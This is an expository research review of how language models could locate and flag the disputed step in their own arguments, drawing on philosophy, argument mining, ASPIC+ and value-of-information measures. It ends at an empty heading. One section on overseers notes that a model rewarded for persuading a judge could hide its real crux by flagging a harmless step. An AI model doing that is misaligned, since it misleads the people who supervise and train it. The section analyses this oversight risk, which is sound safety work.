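# Training language models to locate and flag the contestable step in their own arguments

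## What a contestable step is, and what marking it would achieve

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. People now ask these models for facts and also for advice, such as whether to accept a treatment or how to vote on a ballot measure, and the model replies with a recommendation and an argument for it. Many of these questions have no established answer, and informed people disagree about them. Often they disagree about only one step in the argument and would accept the rest. A model could mark that step so that a reader short of time knows where to look. No study has trained a model to do this from start to finish, but researchers have worked on most of the parts.

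### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. The premises, if true, may guarantee the conclusion or only make it more probable. An inference is the move from premises to a further claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an arguer who wants to persuade as inviting the audience to make that move. The audience can accept every premise and still refuse to make the inference.

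One short argument will serve as the example throughout. It concerns a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

(1) A $15 minimum raises pay for those who keep their jobs.

(2) Few jobs are lost.

(3) The gains outweigh the losses.

(4) So it should be adopted.

This is a practical argument, one that defends a course of action. Whether it is a good argument does not matter here. A step is one premise or one inference, so the example has four steps: the three premises and the inference signaled by "so" in line 4. A flag is a mark the model puts on a step to show readers that the disagreement is about that step, and it may include a probability.

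### Wrong, uncertain, disputed, important

A model asked for the weak point of its argument could reasonably pick any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

A step can be wrong without being contestable. Suppose the model adds that a worker on $15 an hour earns $36,000 in a year of 2,000 hours. The right figure is $30,000, and anyone who redoes the multiplication will agree. The model should correct this step instead of flagging it.

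The model can also be unsure of a step that is not contestable. It might assign a low probability to its own answer about the year in which Congress first set a minimum wage. That low probability is a fact about the model, since any reference book settles the question. The philosopher Robert Fogelin gives a similar example in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005), where two people who disagree about which of two baseball players hit more triples last year can look it up. The reverse case causes more trouble, because a model can be very confident of a step that many economists reject, and a reader can't tell from its confidence that the step is disputed.

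People also dispute some steps that have little effect on the conclusion. Historians could argue for years about what the politicians behind the first minimum wage law hoped it would do, but someone could change their mind about that without changing their view of a $15 minimum wage today.

Finally, an argument can depend heavily on a step that hardly anyone disputes. If a $15 minimum wage didn't raise the pay of workers who keep their jobs, there would be no gains to weigh and the argument would fail. But the law nearly guarantees step 1. An economist might add a caveat about shorter hours or reduced benefits, but would probably still accept the step.

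A step is contestable if some informed people would reject it and the conclusion depends on it. "Few jobs are lost" and "the gains outweigh the losses" both qualify, and for some readers the inference to line 4 does too. A contestable step may well be true, and the model may be highly confident in it. So training a model to catch its own errors, or to report its confidence accurately, does not by itself teach it which steps to flag.

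Both halves of the definition are matters of degree. It sets no threshold for how many informed people must reject a step, or for how much belief in the conclusion must change when they do. The size of that change is the step's dependence, which we can try to measure. The word "informed" excludes people who reject a step only because they misread it, but it also means having to decide who counts as informed.

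### Cruxes

The closest thing to a contestable step in existing practice is the crux, a term from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops. In an essay for CFAR, Duncan Sabien takes a belief A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and looks for a second belief B that A depends on. B might be that uniforms blur class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes. B is a crux when both "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A" hold.

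A double crux exists when two people who disagree about A also disagree about B, and B is crucial for both. The supporter of uniforms would drop the policy if uniforms turned out not to reduce class distinctions, and the opponent would accept it if they did. Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles B, because the two people now agree on what each answer to B would imply about A, and because B is ideally closer than A to something they could check.

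Sabien writes that CFAR's teaching is "currently weakest" on how to find B, and describes "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that the organisation had not pinned down. A later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, adds that the attempt to extend the technique to disagreements of all kinds "has yet to receive formal study".

The two conditionals are also very strict. Together they make A depend entirely on B, and few considered opinions on public policy depend on a single belief. A supporter of the $15 minimum may have half a dozen reasons for it, and may go from fairly confident to mildly in favour on learning that many jobs would be lost. Sabien's essay allows for this with an example in which each party has something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough. The handbook's definition requires only that B have the potential to change either person's mind. That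 looser sense suits flags better, so from here on a crux is a question whose answer, if changed, would change someone's view of the conclusion.

A step can be a crux for one person and not for another. Step 2 may be a crux for a supporter who cares mainly about employment, but an opponent who thinks the government has no business setting wages would not change their mind even if no jobs were lost. Step 2 is then a crux but not a double crux, and flagging it would point that opponent to a claim their objection doesn't depend on.

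CFAR's method gets around this because both people are present. Each introspects and reports what would change their mind, and Sabien thinks people have a large advantage in knowing the structure of their own beliefs. A model that writes for strangers has to predict what would change their minds without such reports. It can't work this out just from its own behaviour. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux using a model's rollouts, the complete answers it gives when asked the same question many times. A crux is a sub-question on which the rollouts disagree and which could have changed the conclusion. A belief that is the same in every rollout is not a crux by this definition, even if people dispute it fiercely.

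### What the dispute can be about

Lawyers have long had a procedure for finding the point of disagreement. In *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian went through a case point by point, passing over whatever both sides admitted, until he reached a point they disputed. Suppose the accused admits killing a man, and the prosecution admits that the law allows the killing of an adulterer together with his lover. If the sides disagree about whether the two were adulterers, that is the question. But the prosecution may grant the adultery as well and answer that the accused was an exile, with no right to kill them. Both sides then accept every stated premise, but the conclusion still fails because the defence had relied on an unstated premise about the accused's civil rights.

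Ancient rhetoricians also sorted these sticking points by kind. ICAR's *Stasis*, an encyclopedia entry from a French research laboratory, illustrates the kinds with a stolen moped. The accused can deny having touched it (fact), say it was only borrowed (definition), say it was needed to take a grandmother to hospital (quality), or refuse to recognise the court (procedure). A slightly different list works better for policy arguments: fact, value, inference and the meaning of a word.

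"Few jobs are lost" is mainly a factual claim, and evidence can change a reader's mind about it. "The gains outweigh the losses" also involves a value judgment. Two readers could agree on who gains, who loses, and by how much, and still disagree because one gives a lost job far more weight than a raise.

A dispute about inference is harder to locate. Another reader might grant all three premises and still reject the conclusion, say because a wage subsidy would do more good for the same money. Fogelin describes a mechanical way to turn such a dispute into one about a premise: adding the line "if *r* and *s*, then *t*" to an argument from *r* and *s* to *t* makes it deductively valid. He rightly calls this hand waving, because the new line is exactly as doubtful as the inference it replaces. Stating the principle behind the inference does help. In the example, that principle is something like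 "a policy whose gains outweigh its losses should be adopted", and the reader who favors the wage subsidy can now see what to reject. A flag on an inference should include that principle, since the step number alone gives a reader very little to assess.

Disputes about words are the easiest to mistake for something else. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from a case of William James's. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about every movement of man and squirrel. On Chalmers's account a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. He offers a test, the method of elimination:

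1. Bar the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, in substance, as part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was, with a rare exception.

The suspect word in the wage argument is "few". Suppose two readers both expect one in fifty affected workers to lose their job because of the new minimum, but only one reader calls that few. If they can't use the word, they have nothing left to disagree about at step 2. They may well disagree at step 3, about how bad such a loss is, and the flag belongs there. If it turns out that one reader expects one in fifty and the other expects one in five, their dispute is factual.

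Chalmers roughly counts a leftover disagreement as part of the original one if reasonable parties who came to agree that the leftover sentence is true would also agree that the original is true, and likewise if they agreed that it is false. This is very nearly Sabien's double crux, though Chalmers had a different purpose. He makes an exception for basic terms, because in a language whose only moral word is "good", barring that word makes a real moral dispute impossible to state. "Should" in line 4 may be close to this case once its synonyms are barred too. He also insists that a dispute over a sentence is verbal only relative to particular parties, so a flag of this kind is again a prediction about readers.

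### Disputes with no shared crux

Fogelin thinks argument cannot resolve some disagreements. He says ordinary argument needs a background of shared beliefs and preferences, and shared procedures for settling questions, such as checking the baseball record book. A deep disagreement comes from a clash between "framework propositions", the commitments that make up this background. The parties can be unbiased and rigorous, accept all the same facts, and still disagree completely.

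One of Fogelin's examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas help individuals who never suffered from prejudice and burden individuals who never profited from it. Defenders reply that a white majority directed its prejudice at black people as a group, so the claim to redress belongs to the group. Each side can accept all of the other's history and statistics and still disagree, and Fogelin says he sees no way to settle the dispute.

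Fogelin is unpersuaded by the suggestion that we bring framework propositions into the open and discuss them directly, which is roughly what a flag would do. He argues that a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs lies behind "the fetus is a person", rather than an isolated claim that could be examined separately. If deep disagreements generally work this way, a flag on a single sentence misrepresents them.

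Other philosophers have resisted parts of this. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects the thesis that deep disagreements have no rational resolution. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, accepts that some cannot be rationally resolved but suggests that a deep disagreement can focus on a single proposition. Davson-Galle's point is more useful for flags, since a flag only has to locate a dispute. It also seems right about Fogelin's own quota case, which Fogelin reduces to whether social groups, or only individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin's abortion case looks more like a clash of systems. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds that Fogelin's paper inadvertently contains two models of deep disagreement, and the two examples fit that reading.

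The opponent who thinks government should keep out of wage-setting may be in a deep disagreement with the supporter. Flagging the inference to line 4 would not resolve that disagreement, but it could keep them from commissioning another employment study to try to settle it.

### What a flag would save an overseer

Flags are most directly useful to people who train and supervise AI systems. In training, a human or machine judge often rewards the model by scoring its answers, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting a reliable reward when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system it supervises. In mathematics, the judge can often check the model's answer against a known one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that when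 correctness is subjective or nobody can verify it, a machine judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds a theory on the fact that checking a small piece takes less effort than checking everything. In the theory, a person with limited time and attention decides whether to accept a model's claim by asking for details and checking those. In the simplest example, a conference organiser checks one requirement of a schedule, chosen at random from J of them. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, which is 5 percent for twenty requirements. Similarly, a reader who checks one random step of a twenty-step argument with exactly one contestable step has a 5 percent chance of picking that step. A flag that marked the right step half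 the time would raise the chance from 5 to 50 percent.

In some ways, the comparison makes flags look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theory to statements that are definitely true or false, and "a $15 minimum should be adopted" is hard to treat as one. A reader who turns to step 3 can't simply mark it right or wrong and still has to form a judgement, which probably requires the rest of the argument too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

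The organiser's 5 percent holds however the model answers, because the organiser picks the requirement at random. With a flag, the argument's author makes that choice instead. Sabien says that people who argue to win may hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hope the other side wastes its time on the irrelevant ones. A model rewarded for persuading the judge has the same incentive to hide its crux, and flagging a harmless step would be a very good way to do so.

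## Writing an argument out as separate steps

A person or program has to write an argument out as separate steps before anyone can flag the contestable one. The wage argument came with numbered lines, but a model giving advice usually writes paragraphs. One sentence may contain two premises and the next may contain none, and the claim that people dispute may not be stated.

### Finding the parts that are on the page

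Argument mining automates the first half of this job. A program picks out the parts of a text that belong to an argument, labels each as a claim or a reason, and works out which ones support or attack which. Suppose a model writes, "Workers who keep their jobs will earn more, and few will lose them. Many states have their own minimums. On balance the change does more good than harm, so Congress should make it." A mining program should split the first sentence into two reasons, set the second sentence aside, and link the rest to the recommendation at the end. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava, 2026) presents a tool in which language models do all of this and then pass the network of arguments to a solver, a program that computes which arguments can be accepted together.

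Models have found it hard to split arguments into units. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, turned 33 existing datasets into 46 argumentation tasks and tested eleven models on them. They scored most tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed items and wrongly marked ones. The best model scored only 0.27 at dividing web comments and articles into argumentative units, even after training on that task. The score is low partly because a unit counts only if its boundaries exactly match the human annotator's. Across all the argument-mining tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.60 when given a few worked examples. It did worse at judging the quality of arguments (0.48). On tasks such as spotting fallacies, asking it to think step by step lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.47.

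GPT-4.1, the strongest model in that comparison, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results are probably out of date. A model marking up its own argument can also avoid most of the splitting problem by writing in numbered steps, though those steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Argument mining is still necessary for arguments that people wrote, from which a model would learn what people dispute.

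### The rule that nobody wrote down

Argument mining finds only what the author stated, so the unstated steps have to be supplied separately. The usual starting point for this is a 1958 book by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains Toulmin's model with his own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject and gives as the reason that Harry was born in Bermuda. A listener can still ask how the reason supports the claim. The answer is a warrant, a general rule that connects the two. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are, as a rule, British subjects.

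Toulmin's scheme has three further parts. The backing supports the warrant, and here it is the nationality statutes. The qualifier gives the strength of the claim ("presumably"), and the rebuttal lists exceptions, such as Harry having become an American. Toulmin called warrants "inference-licences" and distinguished them from additional information, although *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) finds that he wavers on whether a warrant is a statement or a rule. A flag can mark either, because a reader can reject a rule as easily as a statement once the rule is written down.

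The wage argument has a gap of this kind. Its first two lines are about workers, and nothing in it counts anyone else. To reach a recommendation it needs a claim about whose gains and losses matter:

(1) A $15 minimum raises pay for those who keep their jobs.

(2) Few jobs are lost.

(3) The gains outweigh the losses.

(3a) *Unstated:* The policy should be judged by its effects on low-wage workers.

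(4) So it should be adopted.

A café owner could agree that low-wage workers benefit overall and still reject 3a, arguing that lost profits and higher prices count too. With only the original four lines, the owner would have had to object to line 3 and would have seemed more pessimistic about jobs. Line 3a shows that the disagreement is about whose interests to count.

The argument is still incomplete after adding 3a. It relies on the principle that a policy should be adopted if its gains outweigh its losses, and a reader could ask for the warrant behind that too, with no natural place to stop. A sensible working rule is to stop when no informed reader would reject what remains unstated, so writing out the steps already requires guessing where people disagree.

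By 2024, language models could supply warrants without special training. Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024), in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, used a prompt of little more than the words "According to Toulmin model". Two annotators with graduate-level training in rhetoric judged warrants for 150 pairs of claims and reasons. They accepted 61.7 percent of GPT-4's warrants, 26.3 percent of those from the open model Llama-2-70B, and 45.7 percent of the human-written warrants in the original datasets. The annotators rarely agreed much beyond chance, so the exact percentages mean little. Their disagreement also suggests that there is no single correct list of unstated premises to score a model against.

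GPT-4's rejected warrants mostly repeated the reason or the claim, or took the form "if reason then claim", the same empty line that Fogelin dismissed as hand waving. A better check on a proposed premise is whether people on the same side openly assert it. If they do, the model probably didn't invent it. In another part of their work, Gupta and colleagues ran their method on 9,187 public comments about COVID-19 vaccines for children. The most common argument opposed approval because children face little risk from the disease. Its warrant, that children don't need the vaccine, was implicit in some comments, but other commenters wrote it out.

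### Where an objection can land

With the steps written out, it becomes possible to say exactly what an objection hits. The formal system ASPIC+ does this for arguments built from premises by two kinds of rule. Strict rules guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules only create a presumption in favour of them. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, allow attacks in three places:

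| Attack | What it hits | On the wage argument |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A premise | A new study predicts heavy job losses, contrary to line 2. |
| Undercutting | A defeasible inference | A wage subsidy would do more good for the same money, so lines 1 to 3a are not reason enough for line 4. |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible inference | States should set minimum wages, so the federal law should not be adopted. |

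A rebuttal is the least helpful of these for deciding which step to flag. The argument about states contradicts line 4 without disputing any premise. To find the contestable step, one has to ask which step someone persuaded by the rebuttal would reject. Here it is probably 3a, since that person thinks something besides the effect on workers should decide the matter.

The kind of attack also depends on how far back the argument goes. In Modgil and Prakken's example, someone argues that John was in London because he was in Holland Park. A witness, Jan, says he met John in Amsterdam at about that time, which attacks the premise that John was in the park. If the speaker adds "we saw him in the park", that premise becomes a conclusion, and Jan's testimony now rebuts it. The speaker can reply that Jan has a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony to where John was. Likewise,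 if a model cites employment studies to support "few jobs are lost", a critic can undercut that inference by pointing out that the studies covered only prosperous cities. If the model leaves out the studies, the argument doesn't contain the inference that the critic would undercut.

ASPIC+ also has rules for which attacks succeed. According to *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the attacking argument is less preferred than its target, whereas undercutting attacks don't depend on this comparison. A model can flag a contestable step without working out whether an attack on it would succeed.

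Strict inferences cannot be attacked, so rewriting every argument with them would turn all disputes into disputes about premises. Modgil and Prakken resist doing this in every case, noting that it can give counterintuitive results and that people do jump to defeasible conclusions. The largest recent effort at automatic reconstruction uses the strict approach.

### An engine that reconstructs arguments

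Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built an engine called GAAR that turns ordinary prose into a list of premises and a conclusion. It works in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. It writes out the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion. If the argument isn't deductive, it adds a connecting premise on the pattern "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true".
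3. It translates the result into logical formulas.
4. A solver checks that the premises entail the conclusion and deletes any premise that no proof uses. Arguments with a formal fallacy skip this stage, because a faithful version of them is invalid.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as judge checks that the premises are accurate, that none is missing and that none is superfluous. If the result fails, the judge's comments go back to stage 2.

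One of their examples is an argument that abortion is no different in effect from contraception, since both prevent the development of a potential human being, and that the morning-after pill is an even closer parallel. GAAR's first attempt gave a general rule: if two practices share this property and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge rejected the rule as too broad because it would also cover abstinence. The second attempt limited it to contraception and abortion. This narrower rule is closer to the text but less useful to a doubter, who can test a general rule against other cases but can do little with the narrow one except accept or reject it. The solver had also deleted the premise about the morning-after pill and never restored it, so a reader who doubts that comparison has no step to challenge.

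All of GAAR's reconstructions in the evaluation were logically valid, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.2, the best model working from a prompt alone. Validity is a weak test, though, because adding a connecting premise can make nearly any argument valid. Faithfulness to the original is a harder test, and GAAR was only slightly ahead on it. A model judge preferred GPT-5.2's version in 48.8 percent of the cases that weren't ties.

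Ryu and colleagues used the engine to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper debates and language models, each with its reconstruction. The average argument has about eight premises. About 41 percent of premises are unstated in the original text, so a model that could flag only sentences in the text would be unable to flag them.

They then tested whether practice at reconstruction helps with other work. They trained two small Qwen3 models on Arguinas before training them on each of seven critical-thinking tasks, and compared them with models trained only on the task. Both models' scores rose on all seven tasks. Scores rose most in legal reasoning, from 47.2 to 58.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 54.7 to 62.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scores for judging whether an argument adds anything new rose by about half a point or less. On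 the most relevant task, choosing which of two warrants makes an argument work, the smaller model improved from 86.5 to 90.8 and the larger from 91.7 to 92.6.

Results were more mixed for models already trained to follow instructions, one of which got worse at legal reasoning. Ryu and colleagues also left the fallacious arguments out of this training because including them lowered later scores. That is awkward for flagging, where flawed arguments matter a good deal. None of the seven tasks requires a model to identify which premise an informed reader would reject.

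### Training against a program that checks the answer

A program can check some argument skills automatically, which makes them easy to reward. Gregor Betz took this approach in *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model on fourteen kinds of argument analysis with about forty automatic checks. These tested, for example, whether the inferences were valid and whether every premise was relevant. The model learned to produce logical reconstructions, which it couldn't do at all at the start.

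The model did less well in conversation. Betz gave it a passage arguing that school uniforms deter crime, which opened with figures on falling assaults and robberies. The model first replied that the passage contained no argument. It later rebuilt the argument from three premises about bullying and belonging, but left out the crime figures. It didn't add a connecting premise until Betz asked for one. That premise, that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one, is the sort of claim a sceptic would question. Betz concluded that better test results do "not translate directly into better performance in chats".

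*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) offers a broader set of checkable problems, with twelve tasks built on ASPIC+. In some, the model analyses a set of arguments, for instance by working out which claims survive. In others, it changes the set, say by adding an attack that defeats a given claim. A program computes the consequences and marks the answer. The task most like flagging is defeat diagnosis, in which the model must find where the support for a claim breaks down and which attacks are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, solved 82.4 percent of all problems but only 57.5 percent of the defeat diagnosis problems. Its answers were usually close, with an average partial-credit score of 93.6 out of 100.

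Deveci and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using the program's marks as rewards. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. Most of the improvement came from the six construction tasks, which rose from 24.4 to 80.0 percent, while the six analysis tasks rose from 16.4 to 26.6 percent. Learning to build an attack evidently did little to teach the model to find where an argument fails, which is the skill that flagging needs. Gains on outside tests of similar reasoning were at most two points, and some tests showed no gain. This was a single training run on one model. Almost all the problems are also symbolic and supply the premises and rules, so they give no practice at noticing unstated ones.

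### How writing out the steps goes wrong

Sometimes the list of steps omits the disputed claim. A reader who accepts every written step but still rejects the conclusion is a sign of this, as the café owner would be if line 3 referred only to workers and 3a were missing. Adding a premise of the form "if these steps are true, so is the conclusion" gives that reader a written step to reject, but it doesn't identify the disputed claim.

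Steps can also be too coarse. "The gains outweigh the losses" mixes a forecast with a value judgment. If one affected worker in fifty loses a job, the step splits into "49 workers get a raise for each one who loses a job" and "that trade is worth making". A flag on one of these shows the reader whether the forecast or the value judgment is contestable.

Dividing an argument too finely spreads the dispute across many steps. A model could replace "few jobs are lost" with twenty forecasts, one for each industry. Rejecting any one of them would hardly affect the conclusion, but rejecting all twenty would undermine it. GAAR's judge would not reliably catch either mistake, because it checks for missing or superfluous premises and has no information about where readers disagree.

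The most troublesome failure is a charitable rewriting that removes the flaw. Suppose the original argument moves from studies of prosperous cities to a forecast for the whole country. A helpful model might narrow the forecast to "few jobs would be lost in prosperous cities", which the studies do support, and so remove the doubtful step. GAAR's predecessor had a related fault: it treated every argument as deductive and free of fallacies, and often recast inductive arguments as deductive ones. Collecting objections to the original text and trying to match each one to a step in the rewriting can catch such a repair. If a common objection matches no step, the rewriting has probably lost the step it addressed. This check is worth running when a model rewrites its own argument, even if every step looks sound.

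## Measuring how much a disputed step matters

Once an argument is split into steps, we can estimate how much a reader's belief in the conclusion depends on each step, and how much of a disagreement between two readers comes from each step. These quantities differ, and a model that uses one in place of the other will flag the wrong steps. The minimum-wage probabilities below are invented.

### Splitting a gap in belief

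Let S be step 2, "few jobs are lost", and let C be the conclusion that the $15 minimum should be adopted. Nobody can look up whether C is true, so a probability for C means how confident a reader is that the policy is right. That confidence depends on three other numbers: P(S), the reader's probability for the step, and P(C|S) and P(C|not S), the reader's confidence in C if S turns out to be true or false. They combine like this:

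P(C) = P(S) × P(C|S) + (1 − P(S)) × P(C|not S)

The dependence of C on S is P(C|S) minus P(C|not S). Two readers, A and B, could disagree about C in either of these ways:

| | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of S | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in C if S is true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Confidence in C if S is false | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
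| Confidence in C now | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

In case 1, the readers agree about what S implies for C but disagree about S itself. Their probabilities for C differ by 0.35, which is the difference in their probabilities for S times the dependence of C on S that they share, (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.2). A convincing employment study could close this gap completely. In case 2, they agree about S, but B doubts that the policy is right even if few jobs are lost. The gap is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.30, and it comes from the inference from S to C. A flag on "few jobs are lost" would be right in case 1 but wrong in case 2. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* draws the same distinction. Two people can disagree about how likely an event is, or about how it would affect an outcome they both care about.

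Real readers often disagree in both ways. If B has case 1's doubts about S and case 2's doubts about the inference, B's confidence in C is only 0.26, which is 0.50 below A's 0.76 in case 1. A general formula splits such a gap into three parts:

- the difference in P(S), times the average dependence
- the difference in P(C|S), times the average P(S)
- the difference in P(C|not S), times the average P(not S)

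Here the premise contributes 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, the inference contributes 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the third part is zero. The formula uses averages because the effect of persuading B on one step depends on whether B has already been persuaded on the other. Convincing this B that few jobs would be lost raises B's confidence by only 0.10, because B gives job losses little weight. If B first comes to share A's view of the inference, convincing B about jobs raises it by 0.35.

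This split isolates only S, so P(C|S) reflects a reader's views on lines 1, 3 and 3a as well as on the final inference. If B's P(C|S) is low, B objects to something other than the jobs forecast, and we need another question to find out what.

### Value of information

Dependence alone doesn't show which steps are worth checking, because a reader who is already sure of a step, as most are of step 1, would learn almost nothing by checking it. Value of information takes both the dependence and the reader's uncertainty about the step into account. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim with probability p, entropy is

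H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the reader is certain. The value of information of S is the entropy of C now, minus the average entropy of C once the reader knows whether S is true:

VOI = H(P(C)) − P(S) × H(P(C|S)) − (1 − P(S)) × H(P(C|not S))

For A in case 1 this is 0.795 − 0.8 × 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.722, or about 0.28 bits. For B it is 0.977 − 0.3 × 0.469 − 0.7 × 0.722, or about 0.33 bits.

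B can expect to learn more than A mainly because B starts out more uncertain about C. An answer can't remove more uncertainty than the reader has, and a reader who is 99 percent sure of C has only 0.08 bits of it. To make readers comparable, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) divides the value of information by the reader's starting entropy. On that scale A and B are nearly equal, at 35 and 34 percent.

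A particular answer can leave a reader less certain. In case 2, learning that few jobs are lost moves B from 0.32 to 0.40, closer to even odds. The average reduction in uncertainty over both answers can't be negative, but it is only 0.03 bits for B, against 0.39 for A. The same step, with the same probability, therefore matters more than ten times as much to A as to B.

People can also estimate what someone else would learn. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues do this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study of why sceptics and worried experts disagree. They combine one side's probability for the question with the other side's updates. In case 1, B expects to gain 0.33 bits from the answer about jobs. A expects B to gain 0.64, because A thinks the answer that would surprise B is the likely one. A model writing for a sceptical reader is in A's position, and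 may overestimate how much that reader will learn from an answer it considers likely.

### Value of discrimination

Value of information is measured for one person at a time. To find what divides two people, Rosenberg and colleagues use a second measure, value of discrimination, which is the pair's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer to a question.

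The measure of disagreement comes from log scoring, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose A's probability for C is a and B's is b. If A's probability is the right one, B could expect to improve their score by switching to it, and the expected improvement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(a‖b) = a log₂ (a/b) + (1 − a) log₂ ((1 − a)/(1 − b))

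Since nobody knows who is right, the institute adds the improvement A could expect if B is right. The total, D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a), simplifies to the difference in probabilities times the difference in log odds. Value of discrimination is then

VOD = D(now) − w × D(if S is true) − (1 − w) × D(if S is false)

Here w is a compromise between the two readers' probabilities for S. It is the probability whose odds equal the square root of the product of the two readers' odds. In case 1 the readers' odds are 4 and 3/7, so w is 0.57. The institute uses base-10 logarithms, so its figures are smaller than these by a factor of about 3.3, but the rankings and percentages are the same.

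In case 1, D is 0.77 bits now and zero after either answer, because A and B would then hold the same view of C. So the value of discrimination is 0.77 bits, and S accounts for the whole disagreement. Most real questions account for less. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 percent and Bob puts it at 1 percent. Alice is almost sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive, and Bob is almost sure it won't. They would agree on the chance of catastrophe if it arrived and disagree slightly more than they do now if it didn't, so learning the answer would remove about 40 percent of their disagreement in expectation.

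In case 2, A and B start 0.54 bits apart. If many jobs are lost they agree, but if few are lost A goes to 0.9 and B to 0.4, which is 1.88 bits apart. Both give few losses a probability of 0.6, so their expected disagreement is 1.13 bits and the value of discrimination is 0.54 − 1.13 = −0.59. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question like this a divergent crux, because the answer should drive people further apart. The minus sign depends on the scale, however. In plain probability, the expected gap after the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as before. On either scale, more evidence about jobs doesn't bring A and B closer on average.

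To find a question that would help them, we need to know why B rejects the inference. Perhaps B thinks a wage subsidy would do more good. Let R be the claim "no other policy would do more good for the same money", and suppose that A gives R a probability of 0.93 and B gives it 0.27. Suppose also that both readers treat R as unrelated to S, and that both would give C a probability of 0.95 if S and R were both true and 0.2 otherwise. These numbers reproduce case 2, up to rounding, but learning whether R is true would remove all 0.54 bits of disagreement. Writing out the claim behind the disputed inference makes case 2 much like case 1.

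### Shared uncertainty and disagreement

The two measures can rank the same steps in opposite orders. Suppose a reader who rejects both S and R holds C at 0.1, and accepting either step adds 0.4. Readers A and B are both unsure about jobs and put S at 0.5. They disagree about R, as experts from rival schools might, with A putting it at 0.95 and B at 0.05. A then holds C at 0.68 and B holds it at 0.32, a gap of 0.36.

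| Question | A's and B's probabilities | Value of information, each reader | Gap after an answer | Value of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: few jobs are lost | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.14 bits | 0.36 | −0.21 bits |
| R: no other policy would do more good | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.02 bits | 0 | 0.78 bits |

For each reader, S has about six times the value of information of R. But whichever way S turns out, A and B move in the same direction and stay 0.36 apart. S's value of discrimination is below zero only because the log scale counts a gap of 0.36 as larger near 0 or 1. R has almost no value of information for either reader, since each is nearly sure of the answer, yet it explains their whole disagreement. This makes R the contestable step, while S is only uncertain. A reader who wants to make up their own mind should probably look into S first, and one who wants to know why economists disagree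 should look at R.

A language model could easily miss this difference. If it was trained on text from both schools, it may give R a probability near 0.5, the average of 0.95 and 0.05. It would then assign S and R the same value of information, 0.12 bits. No calculation from those averaged probabilities can recover the split, so the model needs information about how opinion is spread, or at least about what each side believes.

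### Why likelihood ratios mislead

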